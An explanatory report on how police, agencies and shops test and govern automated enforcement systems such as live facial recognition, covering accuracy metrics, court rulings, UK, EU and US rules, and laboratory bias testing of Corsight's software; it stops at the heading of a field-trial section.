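# How automated enforcement systems are tested before they are trusted, and who decides whether human investigators stay

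## Automated enforcement systems and the two decisions about them

An automated enforcement system detects or flags suspected breaches of laws or rules so that a person or another system can act on them. Police forces use such systems to find wanted people in crowds, tax and benefit agencies to pick out doubtful claims, road authorities to catch speeding drivers, and shops to recognise people they believe have stolen from them. Speed cameras are decades old, but cameras that match faces in the street are much newer, and the British government is still writing the law for them. An organisation that adopts any such system must decide how much evidence to demand before relying on it and how many people to keep working alongside it.

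Live facial recognition is a convenient first case because most of it happens in public. Software compares the faces in a live camera feed with a watchlist, a set of face images of people the police are looking for. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, set up temporary cameras, warning signs and a control van in Victoria, a busy central district. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (Reuters, 2026) describes two alerts that followed. The first reached an officer in the van within an hour. Officers on the pavement approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go; the police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. The second alert came about half an hour later. Two officers stopped a man, handcuffed him and waited with him until a police van took him into custody.

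The watchlist that day held about 17,000 people, most of them added from custody photographs. Both men had set off the same kind of signal, but what happened to them next depended partly on why the police were looking for each of them, which comparing faces cannot determine.

### From detection to appeal

Enforcement with an automated system can be divided into six steps. The system detects something, such as a face, a speed or an odd pattern in a tax return. It then raises an alert, an output that names a person, vehicle, claim or account as a possible match or breach. Someone reviews the alert, and someone investigates the case. A sanction may follow, and the person sanctioned may appeal. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses only three steps, which are detecting, investigating and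 prosecuting. The six-step version shows more clearly where a person takes over from the machine.

The handover from software to human in live facial recognition is quick. Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, a senior officer first authorises the deployment and a watchlist. As people walk through the camera's zone, the software turns each face of sufficient quality into a mathematical template and compares it with the list. If it finds a possible match, the operator sees the two images side by side. The operator or an officer nearby considers the likeness, the lighting and anything else that might mislead the software, decides whether to approach the person, and records the decision. They have to act before the person has walked too far away.

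Some deployments put more people between the system's match and the enforcement decision. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), which cover immigration enforcement at British ports, a police officer reviews the image, then an immigration officer reviews it. If both accept the match, another immigration officer approaches the passenger, establishes their identity, nationality and legal status, and decides what to do.

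Other systems automate different stretches of the chain.

| System | Detection and alert | Review | Investigation | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Software compares passing faces with a watchlist | An officer compares two images within moments | Officers establish identity and grounds on the street, then build any case | Arrest, or action over a breached court order |
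| Retrospective facial recognition | Software ranks stored faces by likeness to an image from a crime | A trained user judges the candidates at a desk | A detective tests the lead against other evidence | Charge and trial |
| Traffic cameras | A sensor records the offence and software reads the number plate | Staff glance at the photograph; in some places nobody does | Little, beyond finding out who was driving | Fine or licence points |
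| Benefit and tax fraud scoring | A model ranks claims or returns by risk | A caseworker opens the file | An investigator checks records and questions the claimant | Stopped payment, repayment, prosecution |
| Shop watchlists | Software compares customers with a list of suspected thieves | Staff of the shop or its supplier look at the match | Usually none | Refusal of entry |

Retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database for a stored image after the event, is the most heavily used of the police systems. Police forces run over 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, describes two settings for these searches: how many top matches the software returns, and how similar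 a face must be to make the list. A list of ten different people contains at least nine who are not the person in the picture, so whoever reads it has to reject candidates even when the software is working properly.

Traffic camera enforcement can be almost fully automated. The camera's measurement establishes the offence, so little is left to investigate, and a computer can look up the vehicle's registered keeper and print the penalty notice.

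Fraud scoring is at the opposite extreme. A high score gives the caseworker a reason to start looking but no second photograph to compare with the first, so review immediately becomes investigation. American regulators use tools of this kind, which pick out cases for people to investigate. Karanicolas describes two at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the US financial markets. One picks out suspicious company filings from patterns in past misconduct, and the other searches for insider trading by comparing traders who lost money with traders who profited. The Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software that chooses which facilities to inspect.

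In shops, a member of staff receives the alert, no detective checks it, and the customer has no trial at which to challenge it. The main regulator for private users of these systems in Britain is the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

The people who design these systems have less control over appeals than over any other stage, and an appeal can miss the original mistake. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*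 (2026), the High Court of Justice dismissed their claim. The judges considered whether the force's policy of September 2024, which came more than six months after the stop, left officers too much discretion, and found that it did not. They were reviewing the rules for future deployments and did not examine the decision to stop Thompson.

### The reviewer and the investigator

A reviewer accepts or rejects one alert before anyone acts on it. An investigator gathers and weighs evidence on a case, with or without an alert. The two jobs need different skills and take very different amounts of time, though one officer can do both.

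The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, which governs retrospective facial recognition searches, separates the reviewer's job from the investigator's. The reviewer is a trained user of the software who receives a ranked list of candidates and must not assume that any of them, however high on the list, is the right person. To accept a match, the reviewer writes a report naming the features that look alike, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, and confirms having considered image quality, lighting and the years between the two photographs. The report then goes to the officer in charge of the case with a warning that it is not an expert comparison and does not meet the evidential standard for recognition. The force classes an accepted match as an "intelligence lead". The investigator then checks police records, looks for corroboration and makes local inquiries, any of which may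 support or undermine the match.

On the street, an officer can move from review to investigation in under a minute by comparing the images, walking over and asking for a name. The law still separates the two jobs. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), the investigating officer must form reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and must be able to justify an arrest. A likeness between two photographs can help identify someone, but it doesn't show what that person has done since the police took the picture.

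Organisations that promise to keep "a human in the loop" rarely say which of these people they mean. British Transport Police undertake that a human being will always make the decision to engage with a matched person. This promise concerns reviewers, and a force could keep it without employing any detectives. Karanicolas doubts that the phrase offers much protection in any case, because human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". Thompson's stop shows one limit of review. Two brothers may look alike to a careful officer as well as to a computer, however long the officer studies the images. Telling them apart requires a fact from outside the images, and finding such facts is an investigator's work.

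### What accuracy means

Face-matching software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the system raises an alert when the score is above a set threshold. Essex Police, who have used live facial recognition since 2024, explain on their website that a higher threshold reduces the risk of false alerts but means the system finds fewer wanted people, and that a lower one does the reverse. Someone therefore has to decide how to balance false alerts against missed matches when setting the threshold.

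One of the two rates that describe the result is the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of appearances by people on the watchlist that the system correctly identifies. If ten listed people walk past once each and nine set off correct alerts, the TPIR is 90 per cent. Nobody can calculate it in ordinary use, because the number of listed people who walked past unnoticed is unknown. To measure it, police forces put their own staff on a special watchlist, send them past the camera and count how often the system correctly identifies them.

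The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often people who are not on the watchlist set off an alert, as a share of all their appearances. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, part of the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, gives a guide figure of at most 0.1 per cent, or one person in a thousand. The college divides the number of false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera, including those on the watchlist, which gives nearly the same rate when few of them are on it.

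An officer who wants to know how likely an alert is to be right needs the precision, the share of all alerts that are correct. Neither rate measures this, and it depends heavily on how rare the wanted people are.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. With a TPIR of 90 per cent, nine of the ten set off correct alerts. With an FPIR of one in a thousand, about a hundred of the others set off false ones. The officer in the van receives about 109 alerts, nine of them correct, which is a precision of about 8 per cent. Precision is this low even when the software works properly, because so few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. If the FPIR were one in 100,000, there would be about one false alert and nine correct ones, and precision would rise to about 90 per cent.

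Statisticians call the share of targets in the population the base rate. When it is low, most alerts will be wrong unless false alerts are even rarer. In the example, the system produces nine correct alerts per 100,000 people, so the FPIR must fall below that rate before an alert is more likely right than wrong. That is about eleven times stricter than the national guide figure. If the same camera with the same settings were used at a gate where one visitor in ten was on the list, a far larger share of its alerts would be correct. A supplier can quote a TPIR and an FPIR from a test, but the precision will depend on where the buyer uses the camera. The same arithmetic applies to an agency that scores a million benefit claims, nearly all of them honest.

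The Metropolitan Police report a false alert rate far below the guide figure. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the force and nationally, told Reuters that there were ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces in the year to September 2025, or roughly one in 300,000. At that rate, the problem in the example largely disappears. However, her figure counts the alerts that officers found to be wrong, so its accuracy depends on their checking. The College of Policing's *Terminology* similarly bases a "true alert" on a judgement that the two images show the same person, and a "confirmed true alert" on what officers establish after speaking to that person.

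Even a correct alert does not necessarily lead to a sanction. The sixteen deployments whose totals Essex Police display on their website produced 145 alerts, all of which the force counts as correct. Those alerts led to 118 interventions and 44 arrests.

### Why the two decisions are linked

The decision to rely on a system is often hard to separate from the decision about staffing, because the expected effect on staffing is part of the reason for buying the system. Essex Police say that officers spend a great deal of time trying to locate people, and argue that live facial recognition frees them for visible policing and community work. They also say the technology supports officers and does not replace them. Karanicolas finds similar pressure on American agencies from a public that wants government to do more with less. He treats the displacement of human workers, especially those who make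 decisions, as the central difficulty with these tools.

A system's settings partly determine its reviewers' workload. In the example above, the looser system gives reviewers 109 alerts and the stricter one gives them ten. A longer watchlist also adds work, so British Transport Police tell commanders to balance the size of the list against the staff available to respond. A manager who lowers the threshold to catch more people, or adds a few thousand names to the list, is also deciding that more staff time will be needed, whether or not anyone has budgeted for it.

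People also produce the evidence used to decide whether to rely on these systems. British Transport Police calculate the false alert rate twice, once on everything the software flags and once after the operator has discarded the alerts that look wrong. The gap between the two figures is a rough measure of what reviewers contribute. Without reviewers, there would be no second figure, and the first would be hard to calculate because no one would label alerts as false. Measuring how often the software misses people also requires staff, at least to walk past the camera.

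The order of events therefore matters, because an organisation that has promised savings from the first day may have let go of the people who could have told it whether the system works. Investigators are easier to overlook than reviewers, because the system can run for a long time without them. Karanicolas warns that software trained on past enforcement may cope badly when offenders change their methods. A fraud agency that keeps its reviewers but loses its investigators can go on clearing alerts, but it will have few ways to discover frauds that don't trigger one.

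## Who decides: police chiefs, ministers, company boards, courts and regulators

In England and Wales, the chief constable decides whether a police force uses an automated enforcement system, and no single authority licenses it first. An elected commissioner or mayor funds it, and ministers can pay for more of it than the force would have bought alone. Regulators and judges usually get involved later, often because someone has complained.

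| Authority | What it can decide | Evidence it usually has | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief constable | Whether the force uses a system, with which settings and which staff | Supplier's figures, outside tests, the force's own risk assessments | Courts and the data protection regulator |
| Police and crime commissioner or mayor | The force's budget, and who leads the force | Reports from the force | Voters and, on some matters, a panel of local councillors |
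| Ethics committee | Nothing binding; it gives advice | Project papers from the force | The chief constable |
| Home Secretary | National funding, and proposals for new law | Pilot results, consultations, advice from officials | Parliament and the courts |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Whether a use of personal data is lawful, and whether it must stop | Audits, complaints, the force's paperwork | Tribunals and courts |
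| Courts | Whether a force acted lawfully | Whatever the two sides put before them | Higher courts, or Parliament by changing the law |

### The chief constable and the people around the post

The 43 police forces of England and Wales have largely chosen their own tools. A chief constable has operational independence, so politicians may question how the force works but may not direct whom it arrests or which lawful methods it uses. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee in 2026 that about 18 of the forces use live facial recognition in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

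Before deploying such a system, a force must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to the people whose data it will use and how it plans to reduce them. The force writes the assessment itself, often using the supplier's figures, and has to consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce.

Merseyside Police was considering officer-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone on the street and searches for the face in police records. Its assessment revealed some 300,000 custody photographs that were overdue for deletion, and concern about those images has kept the force from deploying facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, which cites the Liverpool Echo. The High Court had ruled in 2012 that the police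 were keeping some custody images unlawfully. Merseyside's concern is unrelated to the software's accuracy, and no accuracy test would have uncovered the problem, because software can correctly match a passer-by to a photograph that the police had no right to keep.

Other forces have gone ahead. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, reported that practice differed between the forces whose deployments he had recently watched. His office reviews and advises on police use of cameras and biometrics, but he cannot order a force to change its practice.

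A police and crime commissioner, or in some areas the mayor, sets the force's budget and appoints the chief constable. Commissioners can ask for test results, publish their doubts or decline to fund a purchase, but they can't order officers to use a system or to stop using it. Their national association, the APCC, has said its members will work with the Home Office to promote "robust and transparent governance" of AI. The government plans to abolish the commissioners when their terms end in May 2028, and in England mayors or council leaders would take over through new policing boards, according to Nation.Cymru's *Future of Wales's four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul*. Wales has no equivalent mayors, and the Home Office has not decided who would replace the commissioners there.

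Some forces also have an ethics committee of outside volunteers, such as academics, lawyers and community representatives. The best known advises West Midlands Police and its commissioner. In 2020 it advised against continuing with a model meant to predict serious violence, after the developers found a coding error that had made the model seem more accurate than it was. A committee like this sees a project early, while it is still easy to change. The chief constable may ignore the committee's advice, but doing so is awkward because the minutes are published.

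The IOPC investigates misconduct by individual police officers. In October 2026 it urged police chiefs to review their AI policies after forces referred cases of staff allegedly using AI in ways those policies did not allow. Its director general, Rachel Watson, said it would be concerning if some forces still had no AI policy. An officer could face dismissal for breaking rules that the force had never properly explained.

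### PoliceAI and the move to national buying

PoliceAI, a national centre within the College of Policing, is meant to reduce this variation. It has £75 million over three years to identify, test and spread AI tools, according to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. The plans for the centre include a registry of the tools forces use and the checks they have made on each one. A chief constable could then look up what another force had learned about a product before buying it, which would be better than asking the supplier.

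The registry would give chief constables better evidence and leave the decision with them. Whether the evidence is good enough will depend partly on how PoliceAI handles two conflicting jobs, testing tools and getting them into use. In its first year it will run pilots in up to ten forces, testing software that sorts and summarises digital evidence. The Home Office announced that the pilots would run over 2026–27 and that the tools would go to all forces in 2027. Ministers set this date for national use before the pilots had produced results, so a tester who finds a serious fault will have to disappoint them.

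Chief constables may also lose some of their freedom to choose technology. The government wants a new National Police Service to buy it centrally, to save money and introduce it faster. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, the government thinks adoption across forces has been patchy. The committee, made up of members of Parliament, will examine the proposal and whether technology already in use is delivering its intended benefits. It also points to a failed attempt to modernise the Police National Database, a project officials abandoned because of problems with time, cost and quality. One national buyer could pay for better testing than 43 forces can separately, but a bad choice would then affect all of them.

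### What judges require of a force

The leading British case on police facial recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments of live facial recognition, in December 2017 and March 2018. The court found that the force had acted unlawfully in three ways. Its rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also failed to meet the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and other protected groups.

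On the equality duty, the judges asked what South Wales Police had done to find out whether the software was biased. The force had never tried to establish, through its own tests or anyone else's, whether the error rates differed unacceptably by race or sex. The judges understood why the supplier had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but held that the force could not pass its duty on to anyone else. The force also argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, because people also misidentify faces.

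South Wales Police lost on this point because it had not made reasonable inquiries into whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. *Bridges* therefore requires a force to make those inquiries, but the judges did not say how large a gap between the error rates for Black and white faces would be too large, or how many people a test should include. Once a force has the results, the chief constable decides whether they are acceptable and can stop using the system in response, as Essex Police did when it paused its deployments.

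On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed Thompson and Carlo's case because the Metropolitan Police's written policy sufficiently limited officers' discretion, which South Wales Police's policy had failed to do. The European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law". For live facial recognition, this means the public must be able to read the rules, and the rules must constrain the officers who apply them. A force can meet this requirement by drafting a better policy, without changing the software or showing that it catches more criminals.

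Courts also act late and only when someone brings a case. The judgment in Bridges's favour came more than two and a half years after the first deployment he challenged. Someone the cameras scan without raising an alert may never learn enough to complain.

### Ministers and the planned law

Ministers do not approve individual police deployments, but their spending affects how many there are. The government is already paying for 40 more live facial recognition units, which will triple the number available. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that the Home Office had not formally assessed how the cameras affect local crime rates or how they compare with traditional methods. She promised an impact assessment to accompany the new legislation.

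Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, has criticised using live facial recognition before legislating for it. In May 2026 he asked Scottish ministers to pass a law before Police Scotland uses it at all, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*. The justice secretary, Neil Gray, replied that a commitment to legislate would be premature because Scottish policing bodies were at least two years from a workable business case. He added that any use would have to be lawful first. Scotland can wait because it has no deployments to regulate. Mahmood has roughly 18 forces already using the technology, and she maintains that common law powers, court rulings and data protection law give them a sufficient legal basis for now.

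The Home Office published its plans for England and Wales on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that drew 13,845 responses. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes a specific law that would allow police to use facial recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present, and only proportionately. Police technologies would have to pass rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. *Bridges* had let a force either test the software itself or rely on someone else's verification. The new rule would remove the first option and add age to the characteristics the judges had considered.

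The government has been less exact about proportionality. It would weigh the scale of a deployment and its effect on people's rights as well as the seriousness of the crime, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Many respondents wanted a stricter rule that allowed police to use the technology only where less intrusive methods would fail, which would have forced police to show that they had considered the alternatives.

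#### Could the watchdog stop a deployment?

The plans include a new independent watchdog, but accounts of its powers differ. Biometric Update described a body that could pause deployments. The Home Office says the watchdog would pursue enforcement action against a force that broke the rules and, in extreme cases, a court could issue an injunction to prevent further use. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* gives the same account. The Home Office's formal response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), refers more generally to powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards". On the government's own description, then, the watchdog would have to ask a court to stop a deployment, and a force that disagreed could keep its cameras running until the court ordered it to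 stop.

The ICO already has a more direct power under the Data Protection Act 2018. It can send a police force or company an enforcement notice ordering it to stop using personal data in a particular way, although an appeal to a tribunal can delay the order. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face scans and fingerprints to record when staff came to work.

The ICO intends to keep this role. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it argued that data protection law must remain central. It supports a single specialist regulator but warned of contradictory decisions, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*. For example, a force might satisfy the specialist regulator about bias and then learn from the ICO that it should not have kept the photographs on its watchlist.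 The ICO proposes writing more specific rules into the law so that every regulator works from the same text.

Webster welcomed the plans and published a list of questions they leave open. He asked who will decide whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, what will go into the law and what into a code of practice, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The first question matters most for testing, because a requirement for independent tests has little effect until someone has the job of reading the results and the authority to reject a system that does badly.

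The police already have to take account of the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the Home Secretary issues under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. A breach does not by itself make a force liable in court, but judges may take it into account. Big Brother Watch objects to the November plans for this reason, calling codes that "offer little legal accountability if breached" an inadequate answer to the consultation. It wants the government to stop expanding facial recognition until the safeguards are in place. The strength of its objection will depend on the bill's wording, because Parliament can make a duty in a code directly enforceable.

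That wording is not yet public. The new rules are to form part of the Police Reform Bill, which Mahmood said on 18 November 2026 would go before Parliament in the spring, according to LBC's *Police forces in England and Wales to be restructured into local commands*. Members of both Houses can then amend it. Until it comes into force, *Bridges*, the equality duty and data protection law continue to govern what the police do.

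The Home Office will be writing rules that could also apply to itself, because the planned framework would cover public bodies beyond the police. The watchdog may therefore have to take enforcement action against the department that created it. The Home Office is considering more trials of live facial recognition for immigration enforcement, at transport hubs and busy events, and these could cover civil breaches of immigration law as well as crimes. Its earlier trials at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, recorded 10,264 faces and two alerts, IBTimes UK reported.

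### European and American rules

The European Union has taken more of the decision away from the police. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned them from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

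The Act has further rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many police uses of AI and software that decides who is eligible for public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Those people must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. When a system identifies people at a distance, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

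This two-person rule resembles the double check that the Home Office uses at British ports, and it is stricter than the quick review by one officer that can precede a street stop. However, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt the police, who are among the most likely users. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and they don't cover every kind of enforcement. For example, the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud.

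In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set minimum practices for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer the people affected a way to appeal. The office gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using any noncompliant system.

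An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, publish a summary and review the decision every year. Outsiders can criticise the decision using this record, but the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system and doesn't need outside approval.

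M-25-21 does not bind city police departments, so local councils have made their own rules. San Francisco's governing board banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019 and required them to seek its approval for other surveillance technology. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for two years, apparently outside the council's limits. The police didn't have to buy the system, so the council's control over police purchases did not cover it.

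### Shops, banks and platforms

A British shop needs no permit to install facial recognition. Whoever is responsible for security or losses from theft usually decides, with approval from senior managers or the board if the contract is large. The company must write a data protection impact assessment and, if it has a data protection officer, seek the officer's advice. Managers may overrule that advice, but they will have to explain why if the Information Commissioner's Office investigates.

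Much of the practical control depends on the contract with the supplier, which can determine who sets the threshold, who may add a face to the watchlist, whether other shops receive that face, and whether the supplier or the shop reviews the alerts. A retailer whose contract doesn't let it see records of individual alerts cannot calculate their precision, and one that may not run its own tests must rely on the supplier's error rates. South Wales Police were in this position in *Bridges*, but the equality duty they were found to have breached does not bind an ordinary shop.

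Banks divide responsibility more formally because financial regulators insist on it. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has expected the larger ones to make a named senior manager responsible for the risks of their models and to have people independent of the developers check the models. When software flags possible money laundering, staff can refer it to a nominated officer, who decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. The developer, the checker and the person who acts on the alert can therefore be different people, each with some power to object.

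Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms may use software to remove posts, but a person must be involved in deciding users' complaints about those removals. The largest platforms must also publish how many people they assign to moderating content in each official EU language, though they are free to choose a low number.

The British government plans a code of practice for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. Jones told Parliament that the bill would make private-sector rules consistent with those for the police "where this is appropriate", according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. Facewatch, which supplies the technology to British shops, welcomed the plan and said it had hoped the government would avoid a gap between the two sets of rules. Biometric Update also reported that one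 of Britain's four biggest supermarket chains is tripling its use of Facewatch.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, wants the code to be mandatory. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, argues that organisations outside law enforcement should have to meet a very high standard before they scan the public's faces. Private businesses can already ignore the existing camera code, and the same may happen with this one if it is voluntary. Careful retailers would probably follow it, but a careless one could ignore it, and a customer it wrongly accused would have to complain to the ICO or sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, but only after the system's mistakes had harmed shoppers.

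A mandatory code would still need an enforcer. Fraser Sampson, a former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner who is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, says having a regulator is "no guarantee of success". He has an interest in the outcome, but Webster has also asked how anyone will enforce the code in the commercial sector. An inspector would first have to find out which shops use the technology, and there are far more shops than the 43 police forces, which publish many of their deployments.

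### Who sets the number of staff

Most of these rules concern whether an organisation may use a system and whether somebody checks its alerts. The budget usually determines how many people do the checking and how many investigators work on cases the system never flagged. In a police force, the commissioner sets the total budget and the chief constable divides it among teams. In a shop, the person who decides how many staff are on the floor may have had no part in choosing the cameras.

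The people who commission accuracy tests seldom control staffing budgets, and the budget holder may never read the test report. A finance director can cut ten posts because of an expected saving that no test has measured. Police finances make this more likely. According to LBC, police leaders heard at their annual conference that the shortfall across policing is set to grow by £2.5 billion by 2030. Ministers have also already estimated how much officer time PoliceAI will free.

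The European two-person rule is unusual in setting a minimum number of people, and it applies only to reviewers. The American practices require trained operators but don't specify how many. None of the British plans published in November 2026 sets the number of investigators a force must keep.

The government's proposed police reorganisation could further separate the people who choose a system from those who have to staff it. A national service would buy the technology, while about 200 local commands would do much of the everyday policing. A local commander might then have to find officers to answer alerts from a system that someone else had selected, tested and paid for.

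## Testing accuracy in the laboratory and on the street

Police can test facial recognition software in a laboratory, using recordings, or in a field trial, by sending people past a working camera. Researchers have tested the software that Essex Police use both ways. It identified 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist who walked past in the laboratory test, but 50.7 per cent in the street test at the same threshold.

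The software comes from Corsight, an Israeli company. Essex Police have run it at a threshold of 55 in every deployment, with watchlists averaging about 2,000 people, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's review of how the technology affects different groups.

### A laboratory test on street footage

The laboratory result comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which used video that the Metropolitan Police had collected in the summer of 2022 to test another company's software. Over five days, 401 people recruited for the test walked among the ordinary crowd past live facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street and at Piccadilly Circus in London, and on Queen Street in Cardiff. The adults came from acting agencies and the under-18s from the police cadets. Most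 made about ten walks. Staff scanned a barcode on the walker's badge each time, which gave the testers a record of 3,988 walks to check the software against.

The laboratory ran the video through Apollo 4, the Corsight version under test, against two watchlists. The first held a photograph of each participant and about 180,000 "filler" images, which were custody photographs of other people. Every walk should have produced a correct alert against this list, and the TPIR is the share that did. The second held only the filler images, so any alert on a participant was false, and the FPIR is the share of walks that produced one.

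| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts in the test | People who set them off | Estimated FPIR, 18,000 images | Estimated FPIR, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

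The laboratory measured false alerts only with the full 180,000 images, a much longer list than police had used in any deployment. At threshold 55 the rate was 0.17 per cent, or about 1 in 570. To estimate the rate for shorter lists, the laboratory used a scaling rule, which holds as long as false alerts are rare:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

Here N is the number of images on the watchlist, T is the threshold and c is the factor by which the list grows. The software compares each passer-by with every image, so each extra image adds another chance of a false match. A list a tenth as long produces a tenth as many false alerts, or 1 in 5,700, and one a hundredth as long produces 1 in 57,000. The TPIR hardly changes, because a listed person's photograph usually remains the best match however many strangers are on the list.

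A false alert rate therefore means little unless the size of the watchlist is also given. Essex Police say on their website that the chance of a false alert is less than 0.2 per cent, which they equate to fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the laboratory's result for a watchlist of 180,000 images, and the one in 57,000 from its estimate for a watchlist of 1,800.

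The estimate of 1 in 5,700 also depends on very few events. Three people set off all seven false alerts at threshold 55, and one woman probably set off five of them, on half of her ten walks. This can be inferred from the average rate for the 60 Black women in the test, 0.83 per cent, because the laboratory calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates. She presumably looked like somebody in the filler images. Without her alerts, the estimated rate would be less than a third as high. The laboratory gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for its rate of 0.17 per cent, so the true rate could easily be twice the estimate, or close to zero.

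The test conditions favoured the software in several ways. The participants' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as their walks, in even lighting and without glasses, whereas police searching for someone may be using a picture that is years old. The weather was bright, and organisers asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the TPIR ranged from 84 per cent on one of the Oxford Street days to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus.

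The laboratory discarded all alerts on ordinary members of the crowd because it had no record of who they were. It did not study people who hide their faces from the camera. It also left out the human check, so its figures measure what the software sends to an officer, not how many people an officer would stop.

### When a difference counts as unfair

The laboratory compared results by sex, age and ethnic group. It first checked whether each difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If so, it considered whether the difference mattered to the people affected. For false alerts, it treated a significant difference as unfair if the worst-affected group's rate was above the national guide figure of 1 in 1,000.

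At threshold 50, the software failed with a watchlist of 18,000. The published averages imply that 19 of the 21 false alerts were on Black participants, who made up just over a quarter of the people in the test. None were on white participants. The estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375. Scaled to a watchlist of 1,800, that rate falls to about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the software fair at that size. The imbalance between the groups was just as large, but the shorter list made false alerts rare enough to meet the guide figure for every group.

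The National Physical Laboratory judged the software fair at threshold 55 with both lists, because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. It acknowledges that seven false alerts are too few to reveal such a difference. This is a weakness in the first criterion, since a smaller test is less likely to produce significant differences and so makes software look fairer. The second criterion gives the verdict some support, however, because even if the results are taken at face value, the rate for Black women with a list of 18,000 would be about 1 in 1,200, just within the guide figure.

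### The field trial in Chelmsford

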